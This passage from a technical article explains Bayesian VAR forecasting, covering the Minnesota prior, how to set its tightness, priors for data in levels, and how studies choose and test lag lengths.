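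Adding up these weights over all the coefficients in an equation gives a rough count of how many coefficients the data effectively determine. In a 20-variable monthly VAR, moving from four lags to thirteen raises the number of lag coefficients per equation from 80 to 260, but the effective number rises only from about 15 to about 18. Extending the model to 24 lags would add less than one more. These figures are only a guide because real lags are correlated, but they show why a few unnecessary lags do little harm under this prior, even though they can ruin a least-squares forecast.

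The lag length still matters somewhat. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2012), in *Bayesian VARs*, found modest gains from choosing it, though adjusting how fast the prior tightens with each lag worked about as well. Estima's *VAR*, a manual page for the econometrics package RATS, recommends normally including at least one year plus one period of lags, or 13 for monthly data and 5 for quarterly data. It also warns that tightening the prior at longer lags suits strongly seasonal data badly, because this shrinks the coefficient on the same month of the previous year, a lag that is especially important in such data.

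### Litterman's forecasting record

Litterman tested the prior on seven quarterly American series with six lags, which meant 43 coefficients per equation. The forecasts covered 1971 to 1975, at horizons of one to eight quarters. The table gives the root mean squared error divided by that of a no-change forecast, averaged over the eight horizons:

| Series | No prior | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.1 |
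|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Inflation | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Investment | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Change in inventories | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Commercial paper rate | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Money supply | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

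All four tightness settings gave more accurate forecasts than least squares for every series, and they differed from one another by much less than the gain from using a prior at all. Litterman judged 0.2 the best overall. Because he had based this choice on the same forecasts, he then kept the setting fixed for 1976 to 1979 and compared the results with those of two commercial forecasters, Data Resources and Chase Econometrics. Two quarters ahead, the Bayesian VAR was more accurate than both on inflation and ranked between them on output growth and unemployment.

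In May 1980 Litterman began issuing monthly forecasts from a similar model with six variables. His first forecast was that unemployment would rise from 6.1 per cent to above 11 per cent by the end of 1982, while the leading commercial services expected a peak between 7.5 and 8.2 per cent. The actual rate reached 10.8 per cent. Over five years, however, the model's record was mixed. According to Karlsson, it did best for output, investment and unemployment, but was among the worst for inflation and the Treasury bill rate.

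### Litterman's version and the conjugate version

To keep the calculations manageable, Litterman replaced the shock covariance matrix Σ with a fixed diagonal matrix with entries σᵢ². This ignores any correlation between shocks, such as this quarter's surprises in output and in unemployment, but it allows each equation to be estimated separately. Estimating the seven-variable system jointly would have required inverting a matrix with 301 rows, which was computationally demanding at the time.

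The main alternative treats Σ as unknown and allows correlations between all the shocks. It uses a natural conjugate prior, which means that the prior and the posterior have the same mathematical form:

β | Σ ~ N(β₀, Σ ⊗ V),  Σ ~ inverse Wishart

Here β stacks the coefficients of all the equations, β₀ contains their prior means, and the inverse Wishart is a standard distribution for covariance matrices. The notation Σ ⊗ V means that the prior covariance matrix of the coefficients in equation i is V multiplied by the i-th diagonal entry of Σ. The posterior mean of the coefficient matrix A is then

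(V⁻¹ + X′X)⁻¹(V⁻¹A₀ + X′Y)

where A₀ holds the prior means and X and Y are the data matrices from the first section. Formulas also exist for the one-step forecast density and the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives to the observed data after averaging over the prior.

All the equations must share the same V. The same entry of V therefore applies to the first lag of inflation in the inflation equation, where it is an own lag, and in the output equation, where it is the lag of another variable. A forecaster cannot shrink that lag's coefficient more in one equation than in the other, so θ must equal one. In the 20-variable example with 13 lags, setting θ to one raises the effective number of coefficients per equation from about 18 to about 93 if γ stays at 0.2. Karlsson therefore suggests a smaller γ for this version.

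Sharing V across equations also makes large systems computable. All the equations use the same artificial observations, and so the same matrix V⁻¹ + X′X, which has one row for each coefficient in a single equation. Koop's largest system has 168 variables and four lags, so this matrix has 673 rows. A forecaster who wants both a full Σ and different shrinkage for own and other lags can no longer estimate the equations separately, and the matrix has 113,064 rows. Storing it would take about 100 gigabytes, compared with less than 4 megabytes for the smaller one, and the work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its size. Litterman's version also avoids the large matrix, but only because it assumes that the shocks are uncorrelated across equations.

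Later asymmetric conjugate priors relax the restriction by allowing different shrinkage for own and other lags. They apply to a rewritten VAR in which each equation also contains the current values of the variables in the equations before it. This leaves the shocks uncorrelated across equations, so each equation can have its own conjugate prior. Doan, Litterman and Sims (1983), in *Forecasting and Conditional Projection Using Realistic Prior Distributions*, had already considered rewriting the system this way, but objected that normal priors on the rewritten coefficients could not treat all the variables symmetrically.

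Litterman's version of the prior and the conjugate version can forecast about equally well. In an 18-variable monthly system in levels, Carriero and colleagues found that Litterman's version, with θ at 0.2, had root mean squared errors 0.9 per cent higher on average than the conjugate version. With θ raised to one, the gap grew to 10.6 per cent. They concluded that Litterman's diagonal covariance matrix reduces accuracy and that stronger shrinkage of other variables' lags makes up for it.

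The second half of this conclusion is easier to accept than the first. When θ is one, σᵢ² cancels out of Litterman's formula and leaves the conjugate posterior mean above, so a diagonal covariance matrix cannot make the one-step point forecasts worse, though it can affect the forecast densities. A more likely cause is that Litterman's original version lacked two further priors for data in levels, which the conjugate version in this comparison included. Carriero and colleagues found a loss of similar size when they removed those priors.

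### How to set the tightness

The simplest method is to use 0.2, which is still the default in RATS. Estima suggests combining it with a θ of 0.5 in systems of up to five equations, but considers that too loose for larger ones.

Early evidence suggested that the exact overall prior variance matters little in systems of moderate size. Doan and colleagues used ten monthly series and varied this variance from one hundredth of their preferred value to ten times it, and the accuracy of one-month forecasts changed little. They found that others would not need to repeat the search, which cost about $3,000 in computer time.

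A fixed tightness of 0.2 is harder to defend as the system grows. In a quarterly VAR in growth rates with four lags and equal shrinkage of all variables, the prior then implies that the lags explain roughly 15 per cent of a series' variance with 3 variables, 53 per cent with 20 and 91 per cent with 168. These figures assume that the predictors are uncorrelated and no more variable than their own shocks. The last figure is implausible for most growth rates. Keeping the share at 15 per cent would require a tightness of about 0.08 with 20 variables and 0.03 with 168.

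Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin, whose conjugate version of the prior Koop adopted for large systems, chose the prior's tightness by matching the fit of a small VAR. The forecaster first estimates a small VAR for a few key series by least squares on an early part of the data and records how closely it fits them. The forecaster then chooses the tightness that gives the larger system the same average fit for those series over the same period. Extra predictors would otherwise improve the in-sample fit automatically, so the method shrinks larger systems more. The small VAR's fit is a somewhat arbitrary target, however, because matching it does not guarantee the best forecasts.

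A third method is to choose the tightness with the highest marginal likelihood:

p(Y | γ) = ∫ p(Y | A, Σ) p(A, Σ | γ) dA dΣ

Suppose least squares gives 100 coefficients, each with a standard error of 0.05, and the prior has mean zero and a single standard deviation for all of them. If the average squared estimate is 0.005, sampling error accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of it. The marginal likelihood is highest when the prior variance equals the remaining 0.0025, which means a prior standard deviation of 0.05. If the average squared estimate were only 0.0025, sampling error would account for all of it, and the marginal likelihood would be highest with a prior variance of zero, which shrinks every coefficient to zero.

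This criterion is closely related to forecasting, because the log marginal likelihood can be written as a sum of one-step log scores:

ln p(Y | γ) = Σₜ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, γ)

Each term of the marginal likelihood measures how well the model predicts the next observation from earlier data, so fitting noise doesn't raise it. The forecaster can also use the marginal likelihood to compare lag lengths. Carriero and colleagues tried 16 values between 0.01 and 5 for γ, which controls the prior's tightness, and the marginal likelihood was highest at 0.15 at every forecast date. Using 0.15 reduced root mean squared errors by only 1.4 per cent on average compared with the conventional 0.2. When they also chose the lag length by marginal likelihood, they selected a looser prior in the years when they selected fewer lags.

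The criterion scores all the variables, even if the forecaster cares about only two or three of them. It also uses only one-step forecasts, although the best tightness may depend on the horizon. Doan and colleagues found that somewhat tighter priors did better at twelve months than at one.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2015), in *Prior Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, treated the tightness as an unknown parameter with its own prior. In Karlsson's description, that prior peaks at the conventional 0.2 and has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the data can easily move the tightness away from 0.2. The scale terms σᵢ also become unknown parameters. A simulation repeatedly proposes new values for all these settings. It always accepts a proposal that raises the marginal likelihood multiplied by the prior, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. For each retained draw of the settings, it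 then simulates coefficients and future shocks. The resulting forecast density averages over many plausible degrees of shrinkage, whereas choosing the single best value treats the tightness as known exactly.

Giannone and colleagues tested the method on American data in log levels with 3, 7 and 22 variables. Karlsson reports that the forecasts improved as variables were added, while those from VARs estimated by least squares did not. The 22-variable system also forecast the GDP price index and the federal funds rate one quarter ahead better than a factor model built from 149 series.

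### Two further priors for data in levels

The basic Minnesota prior has a weakness when the data are in levels, because it restricts each coefficient separately while long-run forecasts depend heavily on their sum. With a tightness of 0.2 and 13 lags, the sum of a variable's own lag coefficients has a prior mean of one and a standard deviation of about 0.25. Sums of 0.75 and 1.25 are therefore both quite plausible under the prior. In a one-variable model, a sum of 0.75 makes the series return to a fixed average fairly quickly, while a sum of 1.25 makes it explode.

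A sum slightly below one can also cause trouble. The equation yₜ = 0.2 + 0.98yₜ₋₁ has a long-run average of 10, and a series that starts at 0 and follows it without shocks rises to about 8.7 over 100 quarters. A forecaster who uses this equation to explain such a rise would conclude that all of it was predictable from the first observation and that growth is about to fade. A random walk with drift produces the same total rise but implies that growth will continue. Sims warned in 1993 that VARs in levels tend to attribute too much of the past to predictable paths of this kind.

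Doan and colleagues introduced a sum-of-coefficients prior that addresses the problem. It adds one artificial observation per variable. For variable i, the outcome and all the lags of that variable equal ȳᵢ/μ, where ȳᵢ is its average over the first few observations. Every other entry, including the one for the intercept, is zero. In the equation for variable i, this gives

ȳᵢ/μ = (ȳᵢ/μ) × (sum of own lag coefficients) + error

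which pulls the sum towards one. If the series starts near 100 and has typical shocks of 1, the usual setting μ = 1 gives the sum a standard deviation of only 0.01 under this prior. In the other equations, the same observation pulls the sum of the coefficients on variable i towards zero. As μ approaches zero, the model becomes a VAR in differences.

That limit excludes cointegration, in which several series wander individually but keep a stable relation, as consumption and income may. The initial-observation prior allows it. This prior adds a single artificial observation in which all the variables equal their early averages at once, and divides the outcomes, the lags and the intercept entry by a constant δ. This favours models that predict no change when every variable is at its early average. When δ is very small, either all the series are stationary around their early averages, or at least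 some of them wander without any built-in drift. Sims and Zha (1998), in *Bayesian methods for dynamic multivariate models*, developed a widely used prior along these lines, and Carriero and colleagues used a close variant as their baseline, setting both μ and δ to one.

They compared this levels model with a VAR in growth rates that had the basic Minnesota prior, and converted forecasts of trending series to growth rates before scoring them. Over 1986 to 2010, the average root mean squared error of the growth-rate model was only 0.4 per cent lower. The levels model was more accurate in about 63 per cent of the combinations of series and horizon, but the growth-rate model did much better at long horizons for a few series, including weekly hours and the federal funds rate. The two models were also similarly accurate for France and Canada, but the levels model had a clearer advantage of about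 2 per cent for Britain.

When Carriero and colleagues removed the two extra priors, the root mean squared errors of the levels model were on average about 11 per cent higher than those of the growth-rate model, or about 23 per cent higher in terms of mean squared error. They recommend working in differences if the forecaster uses only the basic Minnesota prior, and adding both extra priors if the data stay in levels. Overall, they prefer using levels with both extra priors.

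## Which lag lengths and benchmarks do Koop, Korobilis and other forecasters use?

Carriero and colleagues used thirteen monthly lags in their levels models, which matches Estima's advice to include a year plus one period. Koop and Korobilis mostly work with quarterly data and use four lags regardless of the number of variables. Koop used four lags in VARs with up to 168 variables. *Large Time-Varying Parameter VARs*, by Koop and Korobilis, uses four lags in models whose coefficients and shock sizes change over time. *VAR forecasting using Bayesian variable selection* (Korobilis, 2011) also uses four, with British data and a method that can remove individual coefficients from the model.

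| | Koop | Koop and Korobilis | Korobilis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | US, quarterly, 1959–2008 | US, quarterly, 1959–2010 | UK, quarterly, 1971–2008 |
| Target series | GDP growth, change in inflation, change in federal funds rate | The same three | Unemployment relative to its trend, 12-month inflation, Treasury bill rate |
| Number of variables | 3, 20, 40, 168 | 3, 7, 25 | 3, 13 |
| Lag length | 4 | 4 | 4 |
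| Reason given | None | Quarterly data; the prior shrinks later lags more | None |
| Horizons | 1 and 4 quarters, direct | 1 to 8 quarters, iterated | 1 to 4 quarters, mainly iterated |
| Benchmarks | Random walk, factor models | Random walk, three-variable VAR estimated by least squares | Random walk, VAR(1) estimated by least squares |
| Accuracy measures | MSFE, log predictive likelihood | MSFE, joint log predictive likelihood of the three series | Mean absolute error, root mean squared error |

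The choice of four lags is mostly a matter of precedent. Only Koop and Korobilis explain it, saying in two sentences that four lags are "consistent with quarterly data" and that the Minnesota prior reduces the risk of overfitting. Korobilis describes three quarterly variables with four lags and an intercept as the smallest typical VAR in macroeconomics. Chan's chapter on large Bayesian VARs also uses four lags in its example, a 20-variable system.

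### Why a year, and why one more lag in levels?

With a year of lags, every equation includes data from the same quarter or month of the previous year. This helps if seasonal adjustment has left some seasonal pattern in the data, or if firms and governments review prices, wages and budgets annually. A year of lags can also capture some of the slower effects, such as that of interest rates on output.

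Including one year of lags gives the same ratio of coefficients to observations in quarterly and monthly data. In a 20-variable VAR with fifty years of data, each equation has about 40 per cent as many coefficients as observations with either four quarterly lags or twelve monthly ones.

The extra lag in levels follows from simple algebra. Suppose growth depends on growth in the previous quarter and growth a year earlier, with invented coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2:

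Δyₜ = 0.3 Δyₜ₋₁ + 0.2 Δyₜ₋₄ + shock

Here Δyₜ is yₜ − yₜ₋₁. Writing every change as a difference between two levels gives

yₜ = 1.3 yₜ₋₁ − 0.3 yₜ₋₂ + 0.2 yₜ₋₄ − 0.2 yₜ₋₅ + shock

Quarterly growth four quarters ago is the difference between the levels four and five quarters ago, so a VAR in levels needs five lags to include it. In general, a VAR with p lags of differenced data is a special case of a VAR with p + 1 lags of levels. The levels model also lets the levels themselves affect the forecast, as cointegration requires.

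Most of the well-known Bayesian studies fit this account:

| Study | Data | Variables | Lag length | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims | Quarterly, levels | 6 | 4 | 12 months |
| Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin | Monthly, levels | 3 to about 130 | 13 | 13 months |
| Giannone and colleagues | Quarterly, levels | 3, 7, 22 | 5 | 15 months |
| Carriero and colleagues | Monthly, levels | 18 | 13 | 13 months |
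| Koop | Quarterly, mostly differenced | 3 to 168 | 4 | 12 months |

Sims is the exception. Four lags of levels can represent only three quarters of past growth.

Koop used Bańbura and colleagues' prior and their rough grouping of the variables, but with four lags instead of thirteen. This change mostly reflects the move from monthly data in levels to quarterly data in differences, so it is smaller than it looks.

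Koop used four lags in every VAR, but this choice does not affect them all equally. When using Bańbura and colleagues' prior, Koop shrank the coefficients tightly in the larger VARs but not at all in the three-variable VAR, so least squares effectively determined all 13 coefficients in each of its equations. On ten-year windows, the small VAR's relative MSFE for output growth one quarter ahead was 0.89. It was 0.68 when Koop gave the same VAR a prior that could shrink the coefficients on unhelpful predictors almost to zero. Some of the apparent benefit of adding variables may therefore come from comparing a large VAR with shrinkage to a small one without it.

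### When forecasters use fewer lags

Models with time-varying coefficients often have only two lags. Korobilis notes that several leading papers chose two lags to limit the number of parameters. The marginal likelihood, the usual measure for comparing lag lengths, is also hard to calculate for these models. If the size of the shocks changes over time as well, calculating it for even one model requires a computationally intensive simulation.

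Koop and Korobilis warned in their survey that time variation makes the number of parameters proliferate, and a small system is enough to show how. In the standard model every coefficient follows a random walk:

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + uₜ,  uₜ ~ N(0, Q)

The vector βₜ holds all the VAR coefficients at date t, and the covariance matrix Q controls how much they change from one quarter to the next. A three-variable VAR has 21 coefficients with two lags and 39 with four, so the number of distinct entries in Q rises from 231 to 780. The data contain little information about these entries because the forecaster never observes the coefficients.

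Korobilis nevertheless kept four lags in a three-variable model of this kind, using a tight prior on Q and a Minnesota prior on the initial coefficients. Koop and Korobilis used four lags with 25 variables, which gives 2,525 coefficients at each date and would give a full Q about 3.2 million distinct entries. They avoided estimating Q by using a forgetting factor λ. At each date they divide the covariance matrix that describes their uncertainty about the coefficients by λ, which makes the estimates respond more to new data. With λ at 0.99, an observation from five years ago has about 80 per cent of the weight of the latest one. One-quarter-ahead forecasts need no simulation, so four lags remain feasible.

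Kastner and Huber, in *Sparse Bayesian vector autoregressions in huge dimensions* (2020), used one lag with 215 quarterly series, so each equation has 216 coefficients. Four lags would have required 861. Koop's largest VAR has fewer variables but uses four lags, which gives it more than twice as many coefficients in total as Kastner and Huber's. This was feasible because, with the priors Koop used for that system, a formula gives the coefficients directly. Kastner and Huber let the size of the shocks vary over time and drew the coefficients by simulation, which means repeating the main calculation thousands of times.

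The method of estimation therefore limits the lag length more than the number of variables does. Koop faced this limit with stochastic search variable selection, a prior that decides for each coefficient whether to shrink it almost to zero. At every step of the simulation, the standard version inverts a matrix with one row for every coefficient in the system. With four lags, the matrix has 1,620 rows for 20 variables and 6,440 for 40. Koop found the 20-variable system slow but feasible and did not attempt the 40-variable one. With one lag, the larger system would have needed only 1,640 rows, so Koop in effect chose to keep a year of lags rather than use more variables.

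Forecasters can also reduce the number of predictors without using fewer lags. In *Bayesian Compressed Vector Autoregressions*, Koop, Korobilis and Pettenuzzo (2016) replaced the lagged variables with a smaller number of randomly weighted combinations of them. Adding lags then need not increase the number of coefficients to estimate.

### Who checks the lag length?

Koop varied the number of lags only in the factor models he compared with the VARs. When these were estimated on all the data up to each forecast, one lag of the factors gave a lower MSFE than four for all three target series at both horizons. This does not show that the VARs would also have done better with fewer lags, because the factor models had no prior to shrink the extra coefficients. Koop and Korobilis compared many versions of their model, but all of them had four lags.

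Korobilis's method provides a partial check, since it treats four lags as a maximum. Each coefficient is multiplied by an indicator that equals one if the coefficient stays in the model and zero if it does not. A simulation repeatedly draws the indicators along with the coefficients, and the share of draws in which an indicator equals one estimates the probability that the coefficient belongs. The prior probability was 80 per cent in the three-variable models. For the constant-coefficient model with the loosest prior, the probabilities for each variable's own lags were:

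| Equation | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Inflation | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Interest rate | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A VAR with two lags would leave out the third lag of unemployment, which had a probability of at least 98 per cent in all five three-variable models. The evidence for a fourth lag is much weaker. In the model shown here, no coefficient on the fourth lag of any variable had a probability above 45 per cent.

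The low figures partly reflect the prior, which gave each lag coefficient a standard deviation of 3, although most such coefficients are smaller than one in absolute value. This spreads the prior probability of a retained coefficient over many implausible values, which makes the model less likely to keep it unless the evidence is strong. The results also depend on the size of the model. In the 13-variable VAR, the probability of keeping the third lag of unemployment was only 8 per cent. To save computing time, Korobilis made that model keep or drop each predictor in all 13 equations at once, and gave most distant lags a lower prior probability.

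Carriero and colleagues checked this more directly by comparing chosen and fixed lag lengths. Two methodological papers from 2025 also use the data to choose lag length. González-Casasús and Schorfheide consider it together with shrinkage, and *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* proposes a new selection rule.

### What the benchmarks and measures mean

All three studies in the first table use a random walk, but their random walk forecasts can differ greatly. Bańbura and colleagues used a random walk with drift for data in levels, which predicts that a series will grow at its average rate. Koop applied a random walk to data already in growth rates, which predicts that the latest growth rate will repeat. If annual GDP growth has averaged 3 per cent but was 5 per cent in the latest quarter, Bańbura and colleagues' benchmark forecasts 3 per cent and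 Koop's 5 per cent. Relative MSFEs from the two studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same series. Korobilis's random walk has no drift and predicts that the unemployment gap, 12-month inflation and the interest rate will stay at their latest values.

Koop and Korobilis also reverse the usual ratio by dividing each model's MSFE by that of their own full model, so a figure above one means that the full model was more accurate. For output growth one quarter ahead, the ratio is 1.59 for the random walk and 1.19 for the least-squares VAR. Relative to the random walk, the full model's MSFE is therefore 1/1.59, or 0.63, and the least-squares VAR's is 1.19/1.59, or 0.75. The least-squares VAR, which has three variables and no prior, achieves most of the full model's improvement over the random walk.

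They report log predictive likelihoods as differences from the full model, so a negative value means a worse forecast than the full model's. They report no value for the random walk because they used it only for point forecasts. Most of the other comparisons are with restricted versions of the same model, such as one with constant coefficients or one with shocks of constant variance. From these we can tell which feature improves the forecasts, but not whether a different kind of model, such as the factor model in Giannone and colleagues' comparison, would have done better.

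Korobilis reports ratios of root mean squared errors. Squaring them makes them comparable with Koop's relative MSFEs, so 0.90 becomes 0.81. Korobilis also calculated the average probability that removing coefficients would increase the squared forecast error. A value below 0.5 favours the model that can remove them. Unlike the other two measures, this probability accounts for uncertainty in the forecasts.

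None of the three studies uses a one-variable autoregression as a benchmark, so their results do not show how accurately a series could be forecast from its own past alone. A rough test of the convention of including a year of lags is to compare Korobilis's VAR(1) with the four-lag VAR with the loosest prior, which forecasts much as least squares would. The four-lag model was more accurate for unemployment and inflation at every horizon, and the VAR(1) was more accurate for the interest rate.

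## Does the number of lags change forecast accuracy?

With Korobilis's British data, four lags gave better forecasts than one for unemployment and inflation, but not for the interest rate. Marcellino and colleagues found differences of the same kind across 170 American series. They forecast each monthly series from its own past with four lags, twelve lags, or a number between zero and twelve chosen by AIC or BIC at each date. The table divides the mean squared error of each iterated forecast by that of the iterated forecast with four lags, and averages the ratios within two groups of series:

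| Series | Lag length | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| | AIC | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| | BIC | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| | AIC | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| | BIC | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Twelve lags reduced forecast errors for prices, wages and money by 12 to 21 per cent, but raised them slightly for output, employment, interest rates and the other variables.

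The reason is that monthly price changes are noisy. For the clothing component of the consumer price index, the estimates of Marcellino and colleagues imply that the change in monthly inflation is roughly

this month's shock − 0.93 × last month's shock

Most of a surprise in inflation therefore disappears a month later, and the latest figure is a poor guide to the next one. The best forecast is a weighted average of all past inflation rates. The latest month has a weight of 0.07, and the weight falls by 7 per cent with each earlier month. The last twelve months account for 58 per cent of the total weight and the last four for only 25 per cent, so a four-lag model leaves out most of the useful history.

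Over all 170 series, no other method had a lower average error at any horizon than iterated forecasts with lags chosen by AIC, but their average error was at most 3 per cent lower than with a fixed four lags. AIC does well here because an extra lag adds only one coefficient to a one-variable model. An extra lag adds hundreds of coefficients to the 20- and 40-variable VARs of Nicholson and colleagues, and AIC gave very inaccurate forecasts there.

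### The cost of extra lags without shrinkage

Koop's factor models, the earlier example of overfitting, show how quickly this cost can grow. Moving from one lag of the factors to four raises the number of coefficients per equation from 16 to 25. The full set of relative MSFEs, with a random walk as the benchmark, is:

| Forecast | All past data, 1 lag | All past data, 4 lags | Ten-year window, 1 lag | Ten-year window, 4 lags |
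|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, 1 quarter ahead | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 3.10 |
| Consumer prices, 1 quarter | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.33 |
| Federal funds rate, 1 quarter | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 2.87 |
| Output, 4 quarters ahead | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 7.06 |
| Consumer prices, 4 quarters | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 2.19 |
| Federal funds rate, 4 quarters | 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.25 | 3.74 |

The three additional lags raised the mean squared forecast error by 1 to 23 per cent when the models were estimated on all past data, and multiplied it by 2.3 to 5.3 when they were estimated on ten-year windows.

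Estimation error explains much of the loss of accuracy. With 40 observations and well-behaved predictors, estimating 16 coefficients would make the variance of the forecast error about 1.7 times the variance of the shocks, and estimating 25 would make it about 2.8 times. The actual increases were larger, probably because macroeconomic predictors are correlated over time and a ten-year window may contain only one recession.

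Having many coefficients does not in itself make forecasts less accurate. Koop's 20-variable VAR with four lags and a Minnesota prior, estimated on the same ten-year windows, had 81 coefficients per equation and a relative MSFE of 0.58 for output one quarter ahead. The evidence on factor models is therefore of little help in choosing the number of lags for a Bayesian VAR.

### Choosing the lag length of a Bayesian VAR

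Carriero and colleagues tested this directly on 18 monthly American series, which run from January 1973 to March 2010 and include unemployment, payrolls, prices, industrial production, business surveys, interest rates, oil and shares. Starting with data up to December 1985, they re-estimated the model every month and forecast one to twelve months ahead. The baseline was their levels model with both extra priors, a tightness of 0.2 and 13 lags. In the main alternative, they kept everything else fixed and each month used the lag length between 1 and 13 that had the highest marginal likelihood.

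They selected three lags in the first quarter of the estimation samples (until about 1991), four in the second quarter (until about 1997) and thirteen from then on. The root mean squared error fell by about 3 per cent for a typical series and horizon, compared with 1.4 per cent when they chose the tightness and kept 13 lags. Choosing both the lag length and the tightness reduced it by 3.3 per cent. Forecasts of unemployment, new claims for unemployment insurance, the ten-year bond yield and two survey indexes improved the most, while forecasts of the federal funds rate got worse.

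The 3 per cent average understates how much the lag length mattered in the early years. From about 1997 the selected model was the baseline, so the two sets of forecasts were identical and the whole gain must come from the first half of the period. If squared errors were about equally large in both halves, the root mean squared error fell by around 6 per cent in the first half. The first estimation sample had only 143 months of data to estimate 235 coefficients per equation. Using three lags reduces the number of coefficients to 55.

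A forecaster can get much the same benefit without dropping any lags. Carriero and colleagues replaced the factor 1/ℓ in the Minnesota prior's standard deviations with 1/ℓᵈ and chose d by marginal likelihood. The chosen d gradually fell from 1.5 to 1.2, and the forecasts were about as accurate as those with a selected lag length.

The earlier example of a prior applied to 400 months of data shows why. With d = 1, an own-lag estimate gets a weight of 50 per cent at lag 4 and 9 per cent at lag 13. With d = 1.5, the weights fall to 20 per cent and 0.7 per cent, so a model with thirteen lags behaves like one with far fewer. With d = 1.2, the weight at lag 13 is about 3 per cent.

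The selected lag length probably rose because the sample grew. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of one-step log scores, and a long-lag model scores poorly at first because its coefficients are still uncertain. If distant lags improve the score slightly each month, those gains eventually offset the poor early scores.

Something about the data must also have changed, because the selected lag length rose even when the sample size stayed the same. When Carriero and colleagues used eleven-year rolling windows, the selected lag length went from 3 to 6 or 7 by the mid-1990s, later reached as high as 12, and ended at 9.

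These and the other checks give a mixed picture of how much there is to gain:

| Model | Lag lengths selected | Share of forecasts improved | Typical fall in root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 18 variables, all past data | 3, then 4, then 13 | not given | 3.0% |
| US, 18 variables, 11-year windows | 3 to 12 | 82% | 2% |
| US, 7 variables, all past data | 7, then 8, then 13 | about half | about zero |
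| UK, 9 variables | not given | 87% | 1.7% |
| Canada, 9 variables | not given | 67% | 0.7% |

For Canada and France, choosing the tightness helped slightly more than choosing the lag length. The median gain from choosing the tightness was 1.15 per cent for Canada.

The smaller American model needed more lags than the larger one in the early samples. Carriero and colleagues suggest that longer lags make up for the missing variables. For example, output might depend on last month's orders, and orders on the previous month's output. A VAR with both series needs one lag, but a model of output alone needs two, because output is linked through orders to its own value two months earlier.

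The selected lag length also depends on how the forecaster transforms the data. For the model in growth rates, Carriero and colleagues selected twelve lags at every date, including the years in which they selected three for the model in levels. Allowing up to 24 lags in the levels model made almost no difference to their results.

They recommend choosing the lag length and tightness from the data, because doing so takes little computing time and the conventional values may not suit every dataset. But they also conclude that using the conventional values reduces forecast accuracy only slightly in datasets like these.

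### How the best lag length depends on the prior

Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, compared models with one to five lags under 18 priors, using 21 quarterly US series from 1959 to early 2020. All the models had stochastic volatility, so the size of the shocks could change over time. They scored each model by the log predictive likelihood of all 21 series together, one quarter ahead, summed over the forecast period.

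The table shows five of the priors. Each figure is the difference in total score from a Minnesota prior with fixed shrinkage and four lags, so higher is better:

| Prior | 1 lag | 2 lags | 3 lags | 4 lags | 5 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, fixed shrinkage | −63 | −19 | −8 | **0** | −10 |
| Minnesota, estimated shrinkage | −47 | 8 | 10 | **18** | 7 |
| Horseshoe, grouped by lag | −26 | 24 | 40 | **54** | 42 |
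| R2D2, grouped by lag | −18 | **44** | 33 | 13 | −7 |
| Stochastic search variable selection | −65 | **−29** | −39 | −55 | −80 |

The horseshoe and R2D2 priors pull most coefficients very close to zero but let a few stay large. "Grouped by lag" means each lag has two separate shrinkage parameters, one for the coefficients on a variable's own past values and one for the coefficients on other variables' past values. Stochastic search variable selection is the prior that Koop found too slow for 40 variables.

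The totals look large partly because they cover forecasts for many quarters. The count is 161 if the first estimation sample ends in 1979 and 121 if it ends in 1989, and Gruber and Kastner give both dates.

With the fixed Minnesota prior, the one-lag model's deficit of 63 points is therefore 0.39 or 0.52 points per quarter. In a typical quarter, the four-lag model gave the actual outcome about 1.5 or 1.7 times as much probability density as the one-lag model did. The deficit is 0.12 or 0.16 points per quarter for two lags and 0.07 or 0.09 for five.

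These figures are for 21 series together. Divided evenly among the series, the advantage of four lags over one is 0.019 or 0.025 points per series and quarter. For well-calibrated normal forecasts, that is about the gain from reducing the standard deviation of the errors by 2 or 2.5 per cent. The advantage of four lags over two is equivalent to a reduction of 0.6 or 0.7 per cent, and adding a fifth lag is equivalent to an increase of 0.3 or 0.4 per cent. These effects are similar in size to those that Carriero and colleagues found in monthly data, although the two studies measure accuracy differently.

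For all 18 priors, two lags did better than one, by 36 to 67 points, and five did worse than four. Nine priors did best with two lags and six with three. Only the two Minnesota priors and the grouped horseshoe did best with four, the usual year of lags.

Extra lags do less harm under the Minnesota priors, partly because these priors shrink distant lags more from the outset. The variable selection prior does not do this, and it lost 51 points when the number of lags rose from two to five. The grouped R2D2 prior lost about as much, even though it can adapt to the data by shrinking distant lags more. With 21 variables, each extra lag adds 441 coefficients, and the model has to estimate how strongly to shrink them before the forecasts can benefit.

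The estimates from the grouped priors support Litterman's original intuition. Gruber and Kastner did not assume in these priors that older data matter less, but in a four-lag VAR the estimated shrinkage became stronger with each lag. It was also stronger for other variables' lags than for a variable's own, although this difference narrowed at longer lags.

### Longer lags or direct forecasts?

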